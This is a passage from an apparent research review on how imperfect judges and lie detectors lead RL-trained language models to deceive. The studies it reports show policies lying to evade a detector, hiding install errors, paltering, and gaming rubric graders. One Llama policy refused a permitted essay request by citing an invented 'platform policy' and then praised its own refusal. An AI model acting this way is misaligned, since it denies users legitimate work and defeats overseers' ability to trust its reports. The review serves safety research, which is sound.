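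Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, separated this effect from the effect of the number of errors. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on synthetic arithmetic, starting from correct rewards and corrupting some of them. They controlled how many rewards were wrong, whether the errors mostly favoured wrong answers or penalised right ones, and how closely the errors followed the policy's current answers. At the same overall error rate, errors that depended on the policy did substantially more harm than independent ones. Rewarding wrong answers also did more harm than failing to reward right ones.

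In a further test they left self-rewarding training as it was and used the true answers to repair some of its errors:

| Repair | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of missed errors | 66.6% |
| 30% of missed errors | 75.4% |
| 50% of missed errors | 83.1% |
| All missed errors | 96.0% |
| All false alarms | 74.8% |

Repairing 30% of the missed errors helped slightly more than repairing every false alarm. This comparison exaggerates how much more one missed error matters than one false alarm, because there were more missed errors to repair. Whenever the most common answer is wrong, at least as many answers share it as are right. The controlled experiment is better evidence of which kind of error matters more, since it held total error constant.

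The nearest equivalent for honesty would be a judge built from the same model as the policy, or one that developers keep updating from the policy. If the two share misconceptions, the judge's errors could change as the policy changes, in the same way.

Zhu and Kang, in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, also drew their errors from a model's own mistakes, but fixed them before training began. They used wrong answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the answer key for 12,769 mathematics problems, then trained the same model with that key. Earlier work with such keys had suggested that wrong answers make little difference to training. Zhu and Kang rechecked the data from that work and excluded 16.4% of it, mainly because the answers labeled wrong were right.

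With truly wrong keys, performance fell steadily as the share of bad data grew, but it did not collapse. Still, a policy trained entirely on wrong keys did no better than one rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. With several attempts per problem, it solved up to 6.1% fewer problems than the untrained model.

Gupta and Joshi are only partly right to class these as errors that the policy cannot exploit. The policy earned 149% more reward on the wrong keys than on the correct ones, because those keys contained answers it already tended to give. But it had no feature that would work on every question, as "python" did. Each wrong key rewards one particular wrong answer to one question, which is probably why the damage stayed in proportion to the number of bad keys.

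An honesty judge that is wrong about scattered facts might do similar damage, since its errors would not give the policy a general way to deceive.

Knowing the error rate did not help much. With half of the answer keys wrong, Zhu and Kang gave the true rate to the correction method by Cai and colleagues, and it did about as well as plain GRPO. The method assumes random errors, but these errors depended on the question. Mistakes by human annotators had a comparable effect. Zhu and Kang found and corrected errors in 62% of 600 database-query examples from a public dataset. Models trained on the original version scored 5.7% to 12.1% lower than models trained on the corrected one.

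### Real faults and the limits of the evidence

Experiments with planted errors matter more because real judges also have easily exploited faults. Gupta and Joshi, who reviewed 58 studies published up to September 2026, describe a judge model that tended to approve answers that opened like a piece of reasoning. After training against it, 94.26% of the policy's outputs were just "Thought Process:". In another study, 5 of 10 mathematics runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

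The survey's main conclusion is that whether a policy can find and reproduce an error matters more than how often the error occurs. Accuracy still matters, though. In one reviewed study, judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

These conclusions come from a narrow set of experiments. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model. Most of the tasks were mathematical, and the policies rarely had more than 32 billion parameters. Several central results come from a single random seed or a single pairing of policy and judge. The studies also differ so much in models and training budgets that Gupta and Joshi compare only the direction of their effects. The reliance on Qwen matters for predicting which blind spots training will find, because discovery depends on what a model already writes, and Qwen models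 have tendencies that others lack. For example, in one study that first trained models on examples of cheating, two Qwen models then exploited a weak test, while Llama-3.1-8B mostly did not.

None of these experiments planted a blind spot for a kind of deception. The planted features were words, phrases, formats, tones and near misses, and the researchers measured lost accuracy or quality, not honesty. The closest case is self-praise, where the policy's answers got worse while it learned to add a note claiming that its answer met the user's needs. Many of those claims were presumably false, but the researchers counted only how often the policy made them.

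## Training against an imperfect lie detector

Cundy and Gleave trained a policy using a real lie detector, with its own blind spots rather than a planted fault, and then counted the policy's lies. When the detector caught nearly all the lies in the training data, the policy became mostly honest. When it caught fewer than about 70 to 75%, on-policy training produced a policy that lied in more than 85% of its answers. If the detector's misses had been random, lying would have earned more reward than honesty on average only at detection rates below 33 to 38%.

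### From the detector to the policy

The experiments used DolusChat, a set of 65,000 simulated conversations. Each contains background facts (including something the assistant has a reason to hide), a user's question, one truthful answer and one deceptive answer. An answer counts as deceptive if the background directly contradicts it. Training had four stages:

1. The researchers trained a simple linear classifier on 5% of the examples. It reads the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct halfway through the network, at the end of the answer.
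2. This detector screened the answers in the training data. A simulated expensive labeler, who recognises lies, reviewed the flagged answers. A simulated cheap labeler, who prefers a convincing lie to the truth, handled the rest.
3. These verdicts gave a missed lie a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a caught lie −1. In each pair, the simulation then picked a preferred answer at random, with the higher reward more likely to win.
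4. The policy first learned to imitate the preferred answers, which produced the reference model for the KL term. It then trained on the preferences with either GRPO or DPO.

GRPO needs a score for every new answer, so the researchers also trained a reward model on the preferences to predict how well an answer would do. Cundy stresses in *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors* that the detector is not used during the reinforcement learning. The policy can learn which lies the detector misses only through the preferences.

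The probability that the simulation prefers the lie is

P(lie preferred) = e^(R_lie) / (e^(R_lie) + e^(R_truth))

This gives 73% for a missed lie and 12% for a caught one. Cundy and Gleave's paper gives 5% for a caught lie, which would require a reward of about −2 instead of −1. The follow-up paper, *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, gives 12% for the same rewards.

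A truthful answer keeps its reward of 1 even if the detector flags it, because the expensive labeler sees that it is true. False alarms therefore cost the developer money but don't penalise honesty, so *f* is zero in the break-even formula.

### Results by detection rate, algorithm and KL coefficient

GPT-4o judged whether the trained policies' answers were deceptive, and agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

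| Algorithm | Share of lies caught in the training data | KL coefficient | Deceptive answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 0.1 | 8% |
| GRPO | below about 75% | 0.1 | over 85% |
| GRPO | 57% | 0.1 | 93% |
| GRPO | about 68% | below 0.05 | about 90%, undetected |
| GRPO | about 68% | raised | falls towards zero |
| DPO | 82% | default | 15% |
| DPO | about 90% | any value tested | below 10% |

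The 8%, 93% and 15% figures come from only 100 prompts each. Before this training, Llama lied in 22% of its answers, so GRPO with the weakest detector made it lie about four times as often.

With DPO, deception stayed under 25% at realistic detection rates and rose gradually as detection got worse. DPO and GRPO used the same prompts and preferences, but only GRPO sampled new answers from the policy, eight per prompt. Cundy and Gleave conclude that DPO learned how often the labels favour lies but mostly failed to learn which lies the detector misses.

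They support this by noting that DPO's results fall near a straight line showing the deception rate of a policy that lies as often as the labels prefer lies. The corrected 12% weakens the match a little. At a detection rate of 82%, the labels prefer the lie in 23% of pairs, not the 17% that the printed figure implies. The DPO policy lied 15% of the time, somewhat less often than the labels preferred lies.

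A larger KL coefficient prevented deception when the detector caught about 68% of lies but made much less difference when it caught about 90%. At 90%, the reward model had apparently learned little about the few lies that escaped, so a weaker KL term had little to amplify. Very weak KL terms also damaged the writing, and at a coefficient of 0.001 every answer followed a single template.

DPO's deception rate hardly changed with the KL coefficient, but the researchers report this test only for a detection rate of about 90%. At that rate, GRPO was not very sensitive to the coefficient either. The result therefore doesn't show that DPO would be safe with a weak KL term and a detector that misses a third of lies.

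### What random misses would predict

If the detector catches a share *d* of lies at random, a lie earns 2 − 3*d* on average and the truth earns 1, which gives the break-even rate of one third worked out earlier. (Neither paper calculates break-even rates.)

The policy learned from preferences, however, so the better comparison may be the rate at which the labels prefer lies and truths equally often:

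0.73 − 0.61*d* = 0.5

This gives a *d* of about 38%. (The misprinted 5% would give 34%.) At a detection rate of 70%, the truthful response is labeled as preferred in about 70% of pairs. If the policy couldn't distinguish the lies that would escape detection from the rest, training would clearly favor honesty.

If the expensive labeler reviewed answers chosen at random, the lies it missed would also be random. Reviewing 33 to 38% of answers would then be enough to make lying unprofitable, because no feature of a lie would predict whether it escaped review. The detector that caught 70% of lies, about twice that share, still produced a deceptive policy. In the main experiment, where half of the answers are lies, random review would also have needed fewer reviews, about 40,000 to 45,000 compared with about 54,600 for a detector that catches 80% of lies, including the labels needed to train it.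 Nobody has trained a policy this way, and the detector can need fewer reviews when lies are rare.

A policy can learn which lies a deterministic detector misses. Training favours a type of lie only if the detector catches it less than 38% of the time, whatever its average detection rate across all lies. The table uses Bayes' rule to show how many times more common a feature of an answer must be among missed lies than among caught ones before the labels favour lies with that feature.

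| Overall detection rate | How many times more common among missed lies |
|---|---|
| 57% | 2.2 |
| 70% | 3.8 |
| 80% | 6.6 |
| 90% | 15 |
| 95% | 31 |
| 99% | 163 |

If the detector catches 70% of lies, the policy can exploit it using a fairly weak clue to which lies it misses. At 95%, the policy needs a feature that almost singles out the missed lies, and the reward model has few examples from which to learn that feature. With a perfect reward model and freedom to explore, the policy could exploit any detection rate below 100%. The observed switch falls between 100% and the 33 to 38% for random misses, as we'd expect if the policy finds some of the lies that the detector misses, but not the rarest or hardest to recognise.

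### Could something else explain the switch?

The reward model only approximates the labels, so the switch might be due to the reward model's errors rather than the detector's. To check this, Cundy and Gleave trained a second reward model directly on the rewards of 2, 1 and −1. These rewards identified the lies the detector had missed, which gave the second model more information than the standard one. If the reward model's errors were causing the deception, the second model should have produced a more honest policy. But its policy became honest only at detection rates above about 75%, compared with about 60% for the standard model.

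(That 60% comes from the paper's appendix, while the main text puts the standard model's switch nearer 70 to 75%. Both are well above 38%.)

Results from the better reward model also help explain why high detection rates are safer. The model recognised about 35% of the lies the detector missed when the detection rate was 88%, and about 55% when the rate was 70%. Over the same range, the policy's deception rate rose from about 25% to 90%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the modest improvement in recognition could alone explain almost four times as much deception.

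But the response need not be proportional. Going from 25% to 90% deception multiplies the odds of lying by 27. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the selection formula requires only 0.33 of extra reward for that increase, before allowing for GRPO's normalisation. If the reward model scored another 20% of missed lies at 2 instead of −1, the average reward for missed lies would rise by 0.6. So better recognition by the reward model could explain the whole jump. This is compatible with the blind-spot explanation, because the reward model was getting better at recognising exactly the lies the detector misses.

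The templated answers at very low KL coefficients suggest that the policy found some answers that the reward model overrated for reasons unrelated to the detector. But this doesn't explain why nearly all of the policy's answers scored below the detector's threshold. Lies found that way would have no particular reason to escape the detector, so at a detection rate of 57%, only about 43% of them should have escaped.

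The starting model also matters, because the KL term pulls the policy back towards it. In the follow-up paper's version of the 70% condition, the reference model already lied in 39% of its answers, as measured by the original judging method. After reinforcement learning, the policy lied in 57.5%, an increase that the high starting rate can't explain.

Many of the lies that escaped still scored much higher on the detector than truthful answers did. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but caused more false alarms. Other studies have also found that models trained against a monitor's score can learn to evade it, though a strong enough KL term or penalty can prevent this.

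### Larger models

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, by Cundy, Gleave and others, repeated the on-policy experiment with Llama models of 1 to 405 billion parameters and Qwen models of 0.6 to 32 billion. They used an algorithm closely related to GRPO and adjusted the KL coefficient during training so that every policy moved about the same distance from its reference model.

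The main measure was undetected deception, the share of all answers that were deceptive and that the detector missed. For the Llama models, with a detector that caught 99% of the lies in the training data, undetected deception fell from 34% at 1 billion parameters to 14% at 405 billion. The decline with size was statistically robust at detection rates of 80% and above, even without the 405-billion model, which the team trained only once. For Qwen, the decline was clear at 90% and 99% but not at 70% or below.

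The team measured the 14% rate of undetected deception at one strict threshold. They used it for every run, whichever threshold had labelled the training data, so that the results were comparable. In the original experiments, the strict threshold caught only about 80% of lies, so some of the lies in the 14% would probably have triggered the detector at the training threshold, which caught 99%. Still, a 99% detection rate in the training data did not produce a policy that was honest 99% of the time.

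The team also changed how it judged deception, telling GPT-4o to count misleading omissions as deceptive and allowing it to label an answer ambiguous. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained at 70% detection, this raised the measured deception rate from 57.5% to 74.0%. A human reviewed the 33 answers that the two methods classified differently and agreed with the new method on 28.

The same change added only 6.5 points for the original model, before training. The old judge therefore seems to have missed more deception after training than before it, so the deception rates in Cundy and Gleave's experiments may be too low. It is unknown whether their most honest policies were also leaving things out.

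As detection fell, deception rose less steeply than in the original experiments. The team considers the KL control and the reward model's shorter training the most likely reasons. But when they went back to a fixed KL coefficient, the rates of undetected deception were nearly the same, which is evidence against the KL control being a reason.

### Better detectors and sharper reward models

Lies are easier to detect in larger models. In Cundy and Gleave's tests, the detector's ranking score rose from 0.981 at 1 billion parameters to 0.995 at 70 billion. A developer can therefore catch more lies with the same number of false alarms, so training rewards fewer undetected lies.

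Larger reward models need fewer examples to learn the same distinction. The follow-up used about 55,000 training pairs, so a detector would miss about 16,500 lies at a 70% detection rate, 5,500 at 90% and 550 at 99%. A small reward model might treat the 5,500 lies missed at 90% as noise and learn that lying is bad, while a larger one might learn what those lies have in common and reward it. Using larger models can therefore improve the detector but also make its remaining mistakes easier to exploit.

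To track the second effect, the team measured the probability that the reward model scores a random undetected lie above a random honest answer. A value above 0.5 means the reward model tends to score the lie higher. This probability rose with model size at detection rates up to 80%, as the argument implies, but showed no significant trend with size at higher rates. It fell as the detection rate rose. Policies were more deceptive when this probability was higher for the reward model used to train them, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.87 for Llama and 0.73 to 0.94 for Qwen.

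Deception fell as model size increased, even at 80% detection. Better detectors don't directly explain this, because the team compared models at equal detection rates. At a fixed detection rate, a better detector produces fewer false alarms but misses the same share of lies.

The team's explanation is that larger models are more honest to begin with. The smallest original models gave deceptive answers about 80% of the time, partly because they made things up, while the largest did so less than 20% of the time. In most experiments, the reference model's deception rate predicted the final policy's deception rate about as well as the reward model's preference did. In the larger models, a more honest starting point seems to have outweighed the effect of a sharper reward model.

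This evidence is correlational, since model size affects both factors, and it depends on keeping the policy close to its reference model. The target KL divergence was 0.15, and the team acknowledges that very aggressive training may move the policy further. A policy that moved further would benefit less from an honest starting point and could make more use of a sharp reward model.

### False alarms after a change of data

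In most of these experiments, the detector learned from the same kind of data that it later screened. The team also trained detectors on two other datasets: MASK, the honesty benchmark by Ren and colleagues, and a small set of simple true and false statements. They adjusted each threshold to catch a chosen share of the DolusChat lies. The authors' own summary of *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* gives the share of honest answers that each detector flagged when it caught 90% of lies:

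| Detector's training data | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| DolusChat | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43% to 67% |
| Simple true and false statements | 14% | not reported |

Changing which model wrote the answers had a similar effect. At high detection rates, a detector trained on other models' answers flagged more than half of the honest answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A detector trained on that model's own answers worked much better.

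The policies trained with transferred detectors were about as honest as before, at least at high detection rates, because the expensive labeler corrected the false alarms. But the false alarms gave the labeler more work. If 10% of answers are lies, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 0.3% false alarm rate sends 9% of answers for review. With a false alarm rate of 43% to 67%, it sends 48% to 69%, so the detector saves little work.

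Both papers also tested a cheaper version without the labeler, in which every flagged answer receives −1. This comes closer to penalizing honesty, because a false alarm now lowers the reward for an honest answer. An honest answer earns 1 − 2*f* on average, so with random errors the break-even detection rate becomes (1 + 2*f*)/3. Even if *f* is 50%, the break-even rate is only 67%.

In Cundy and Gleave's preliminary runs of this version, deception rose again at detection rates above 90%, and they suspected that the false alarms were revealing information about the detector. This rise did not appear in the follow-up. A Llama policy trained with a false-alarm rate of about 50% and a detection rate of 99% was about as honest as one trained with the expensive labeler. That result fits the break-even calculation, but it doesn't show what happens when false alarms fall mainly on one kind of honest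 answer.

The detectors also missed most of the lies that models told without being instructed to, despite scoring well over all lies. The team usually collected model-written lies by instructing the models to deceive, so uninstructed lies made up only 9% of the lies in the test data for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 4% for the 70-billion one. The detectors' ranking scores over all lies were 0.94 for the smaller model and 0.98 for the larger, but they flagged only 9% and 2% of the uninstructed lies, far below the break-even rate of 38%.

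Some of these cases are debatable, since several of the "deceptive" answers disclose the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful ones. But nobody instructs a policy to lie during reinforcement learning either, so the uninstructed lies may better predict what a detector will miss in training than instructed ones.

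## Recognising the deceptions that imperfect evaluators have favoured

Cundy and Gleave's experiments show that some lies survive training against a detector, but reveal little about what those lies have in common. Other researchers have studied evaluators with weaknesses that are easier to identify, such as seeing only part of a log, having three minutes to check an argument, or being unable to inspect the product on sale. Most of these evaluators rated the quality of answers and weren't looking for deception in particular. A policy can still gain by deceiving them, because a misleading answer that they approve gets the same reward as a good one.

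### Events the evaluator cannot see

A coding agent can do most of its work out of its user's sight. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when people rate such work from a partial record. The paper assumes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of outputs and training rewards the policy for producing the kind they prefer. In its model, the evaluator sees only a log, infers what probably happened, and tends to prefer the run that seems to have gone better.

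Such training favours the policy whose work looks best. Let *V* be the true average value of a policy's work, and *V*_obs the average value that the evaluator attributes to it. If E⁺ is the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates a run and E⁻ the average amount by which the evaluator underestimates one, then

*V*_obs − *V* = E⁺ − E⁻

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing a policy with a reference policy:

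- *Deceptive inflation* means that E⁺ is larger and the work looks better.
- *Overjustification* means that E⁻ is smaller but the work is actually worse. The policy gives up real value to make a good impression.

They prove that a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these failures, compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best. (The proof assumes that the same events always leave the same record.) The best-looking policy has a higher *V*_obs and a lower *V*, so its *V*_obs − *V* is larger. By the equation, it must have a higher E⁺, which is deceptive inflation, or a lower E⁻, which is overjustification, or both.

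In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to install CUDA, a software package for graphics cards. It can skip the installation, attempt it normally, or attempt it with a command that discards error messages. The log shows a success message if the installation works. If the log is empty, the agent may have skipped the step or hidden a failure.

Suppose, with invented values, that a successful installation is worth 6, skipping it 0, a failure with a visible error −5, and a hidden failure −6, because someone will have to find the fault later. Half of all attempts succeed. The last two columns show how each choice looks to evaluators who think that an attempt with an empty log has a 50% or a 90% chance of having failed.

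| The agent's choice | True average value | Apparent value, 50% suspicion | Apparent value, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 0 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | −3 | −5.4 |

Hiding errors looks best to the more trusting evaluator, although showing them has more value. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimate of 1.5. Hiding errors no longer helps once the evaluator's suspicion passes 5/6, because an empty log then looks worse than an error message.

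But suspicion can cause overjustification. If only 10% of attempts succeed, the agent should skip the installation, since an attempt is worth −3.9 on average. The suspicious evaluator values an empty log at −5.4, so it rates the attempt higher, and training favours an installation that will probably fail. An honesty judge makes the corresponding mistake when it wrongly flags an agent that had nothing to report.

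Lang and colleagues simulated this example with a synthetic evaluator, and the switch from hiding errors to showing them came exactly where the theory predicted. They did not train a language model, though, and the proof covers only fully optimised policies. The result also depends on the evaluator not knowing how the policy behaves. An ideal reasoner who knew exactly how often the agent hid errors would discount empty logs by the right amount, which would remove the incentive to hide errors.

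The same incentives apply to DPO, because it learns from the same preferences. Its advantage over GRPO in Cundy and Gleave's experiments may therefore not hold when the evaluator's preferences clearly favour hiding failures.

### Answers that take too long to check

An evaluator may have all the evidence and still lack the time to use it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small models. One answered questions about stories of about 5,000 tokens (words or word fragments) and argued for its answers. Evaluators had three minutes to decide whether each answer was right. The other model wrote programs, and evaluators had ten minutes to test each one.

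The table gives the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted, for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Reward during training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about stories | Model of human verdicts on the same task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about stories | Model of general human preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

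On the first task, the evaluators therefore caught only 34.9% of wrong answers, down from 59.0%. Their overall approval rate rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points across the three experiments, while the share of correct answers barely changed.

Both versions of the story model invented evidence, but the trained version's inventions were more convincing, and it no longer switched sides halfway through an argument. The trained programming model wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. One such program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

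The training reward explains the programming result. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and Wen and colleagues chose the reward to imitate this. Programs that handled simple inputs but failed on complex ones earned full reward in training and later got past the evaluators too.

When they rewarded only correct answers, the acceptance of wrong answers rose much less, so training as such was not the cause.

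A model can give a wrong answer without lying. Wen and colleagues tested a probe that identifies a deliberately sabotaged model's flawed programs almost perfectly, but it did little better than guessing on programs from the model they had trained. The probe may have missed a new kind of deception, or the model may not have represented its programs as wrong, in which case it wasn't lying.

Later work casts doubt on the results for stories. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of what Wen and colleagues found. The software had cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to find the right answer. When they fixed the problems and reran the experiment with the general reward model, they found no evidence that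 the policy learned to mislead. Instead, it seemed to get much better at answering.

They didn't rerun the other two experiments, so the rise from 41.0% to 65.1% and the programming result have been neither replicated nor refuted. In the LessWrong version of the critique, they add that they don't question the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

The bug suggests that training is likely to favour persuasion over accuracy when the policy can't find the right answer. Such a policy can get more reward only by arguing better, because it can't be right more often. The same could happen without a bug if the questions are too hard for the policy.

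Gupta and Joshi describe a similar effect with a model as the evaluator. Researchers trained a policy against a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. When they rephrased the policy's solutions, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, so much of what the policy had learned was probably wording that raised the evaluator's scores.

### True statements that mislead

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) compared assistants before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. In its main test, a shopping assistant could see some or all of each product's features, while the customer, who wanted a particular feature, could see only the price. Each scenario had three versions, in which the assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or left this unknown.

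Training made false assurances far more common. When the product lacked the feature, Llama-3-8B claimed the product had it in 11.8% of cases before training and 67.9% after. When the assistant had no information, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. An honesty judge that only checks whether answers contradict the record would catch the first kind of assurance but miss the second, which was more common.

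The team also checked whether training had confused the model about the facts. They asked it multiple-choice questions, took the probability it gave to each option as its belief, and calculated a "Bullshit Index":

BI = 1 − |*r*|

Here *r* is the correlation between the model's belief that a statement is true and its explicit claim that it is. An index near 0 means the claims closely follow the beliefs (or consistently reverse them), and an index near 1 means the two are unrelated. Training raised the index by 0.285. The researchers conclude that the model had largely kept track of the truth but stopped reporting it. The result is therefore better evidence of deception than wrong answers alone would be, although multiple-choice probabilities measure belief only roughly.

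They then had a language model, o3-mini, label four forms of misleading language. Paltering means using true statements to create a false impression, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risks. Weasel words are vague qualifiers, like "may help in some cases", that avoid a firm claim. The table gives the rise in each form after RLHF. (The paper gives these as percentages, apparently meaning percentage points.)

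| Form | Shopping | General assistants | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paltering | 57.8 | 7.9 | 4.1 |
| Unverified claims | 55.6 | 9.4 | 4.2 |
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8 | 9.4 | 6.1 |
| Weasel words | 26.8 | 9.9 | 9.8 |

Paltering also became more harmful in the shopping test. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each form reduced the value customers got from their choices, holding the other forms constant. For paltering, the loss grew from 0.49 to 0.89, while for unverified claims it stayed about the same (0.58 before and 0.53 after).

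Training increased false assurances as well as misleading truths, whereas with judge S in the worked example it moved the policy from lies to misleading truths. The customers couldn't check any claim about a feature, so they could catch neither fabrications nor misleading truths, and the selection formula predicts growth in every form of deception that pleases them. Outside the shop, paltering rose less than any of the other three forms.

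An experiment would need an evaluator that reliably catches false statements but misses true but misleading ones to show that tolerance of literal truth specifically favours paltering. The closest result is in the follow-up to Cundy and Gleave's work, where counting misleading omissions as deception raised the measured deception rate far more after training than before it.

The labels are also uncertain. People disagreed widely about which answers contained each form, with an agreement score between 0.03 and 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language model matched the majority of human labelers 70% to 90% of the time. A labeling error that affected both versions of the assistant equally wouldn't create a 57.8-point rise, but it could account for much of the difference between forms.

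### Claims of success that nobody checks closely

Some evaluators check an answer against each requirement in a list, called a rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used such evaluators to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B in others. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a panel of stronger models on 76% to 83% of requirements, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92%.

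Every 25 training steps, they counted the requirements that the judge had just begun to credit but that all three panel models rejected.

| Judge used in training | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising while the panel's score levelled off, so the policy was receiving more undeserved credit. These percentages alone don't show this, because they are shares of new credits and could rise without any increase in wrong credits if the policy ran out of real improvements. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

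GPT-4o-mini's error rate before training gave little indication of this. On the untrained policy's medical answers, it wrongly credited only 10.3% of all requirements. At the first measurement during training, 39% of the policy's new credits were already wrong.

The wrong credits were of three types, each making up about a third of the total:

- The answer met only part of a requirement, such as one of two things it had to mention.
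- The answer never stated the required point, and the judge inferred it from the context.
- The answer was on the right topic or mentioned a related idea, but didn't make the required claim.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of the three types was nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. If a judge detected one type much less often than the others, the selection formula would predict that type's share to grow. Perhaps all three types earned the policy about the same reward, or perhaps the categories are too broad to reveal a shift within them. The categories describe how the judge went wrong, not what the policy did to mislead it.

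None of this proves that the policy claimed to have met the requirements. An answer that covers half of a requirement may be incomplete without being deceptive. Someone who reports the judge's score for that answer as evidence that the work is done makes an unsupported claim of success.

The problem persisted even with accurate judging because the rubrics had gaps. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it judged without them. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 while factual correctness fell by 0.85. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and less than 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Answers also grew longer and contained more incorrect claims. The researchers note that this evidence is correlational.

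Each setup ran only once, and the panel consists of language models that may share the judges' errors. But the rise in wrong medical credits under GPT-4o-mini reappeared with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

A judge that reasons before scoring might seem harder to mislead. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared judges with and without written reasoning. They trained both kinds to predict the scores of a stronger reference judge, GPT-OSS-120B, then used the trained judges to train policies.

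Judges that did not reason gave rising scores while the reference judge's scores eventually fell, as expected if the policies were exploiting the judges' mistakes. When the judges did reason, the reference judge's scores rose as well. A developer who treated GPT-OSS-120B as the trusted judge would have considered training with the reasoning judges a success.

When the researchers read the answers, they found that a Llama-3.1-8B policy had refused a user's request for an essay about personal habits, claiming that "platform policy" forbade writing essays. It then added a marker suggesting that the response had ended, followed by a note praising the refusal and an invented policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The same strategy appeared consistently in more than 100 examples that the researchers inspected. Unlike in the experiments described earlier, no one had planted a bonus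 for self-praise.

The reference judge had instructions against such tricks from the start, but the tricks still worked after the researchers rewrote the instructions to target this pattern. They also worked on GPT-4.1. On a creative-writing benchmark that GPT-4.1 judges, the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

The judges' agreement with the reference judge did not predict any of this. An 8-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 89.3 out of 100 for agreement, and a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning, which used rubrics written by the reference judge, scored 89.7. The reference judge rated policies trained with the 8-billion-parameter judge highly, but not those trained with the 14-billion-parameter one.

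The judges with reasoning had learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning as well as its scores, and this may have passed on its blind spots. When the researchers left out the imitation step, agreement for the smaller of two judges fell only from 85.9 to 85.1, but the policies trained with it no longer scored well with the reference judge. Inherited blind spots can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4.1 had no part in the training.

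Policies that started from Qwen models did worse on the benchmark, so the starting model probably matters. Discovery was also slow. The reference judge's scores rose gradually for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. The training used no KL term.

### Blind spots and favoured deceptions

The table grades the evidence that each blind spot made a particular behaviour more common.

| What the evaluator could not see or did not check | What training favoured | Strength of the evidence |
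|---|---|---|
| Events missing from the record | Hiding failures, or doing worse work to make a good impression | A proof and small simulations by Lang and colleagues, with no language model trained |
| Errors in long arguments | Convincing arguments for wrong answers | Weak: the one experiment that critics corrected and reran did not support it |
| Program errors that simple tests miss | Programs that pass simple tests and are hard to read | Moderate: a clear mechanism in Wen and colleagues' experiment, but no replication |
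| Product features | False assurances | Strong within one simulated shop, using small models |
| False impressions created by true statements | Paltering | Suggestive: it rose in all three of Liang and colleagues' tests, but so did the other forms |
| Whether an answer fully meets a requirement | Partial or vague answers that earn full credit | Fairly strong for unearned credit in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, weak for deception |
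| Faults that the rubric leaves out | Longer answers with more incorrect claims | Moderate: a consistent pattern, but correlational |
| Whether the rules and self-assessments in an answer are genuine | Invented policies and self-praise | Strong that it can happen, since Liu and colleagues found plain fabrications that misled two strong judges, but unclear how often |

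## Matching the remedy to the kind of error

A larger penalty works against random misses but does little about a blind spot. Judges R and S from the worked example both have a *J* of 0.75, so the usual adjustment for both is to raise λ from 1 to 1.33. This lowers deception after training from 0.5% to 0.04% under R, but only from 26% to 23% under S. A developer therefore needs to know which kind of error the judge makes before choosing a remedy. They can usually find out by measuring detection separately for each kind of deception and asking the judge again about the lies it missed.

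### Correcting for random errors

Raising λ and taking more samples are the simplest remedies for random errors. Having the judge read each answer several times also helps, as long as its errors are independent from one reading to the next. For the weak judge, with a detection rate of 0.65 and a false-alarm rate of 0.35, the majority verdict of nine readings would catch 83% of lies and flag 17% of truths, raising *J* from 0.30 to 0.66.

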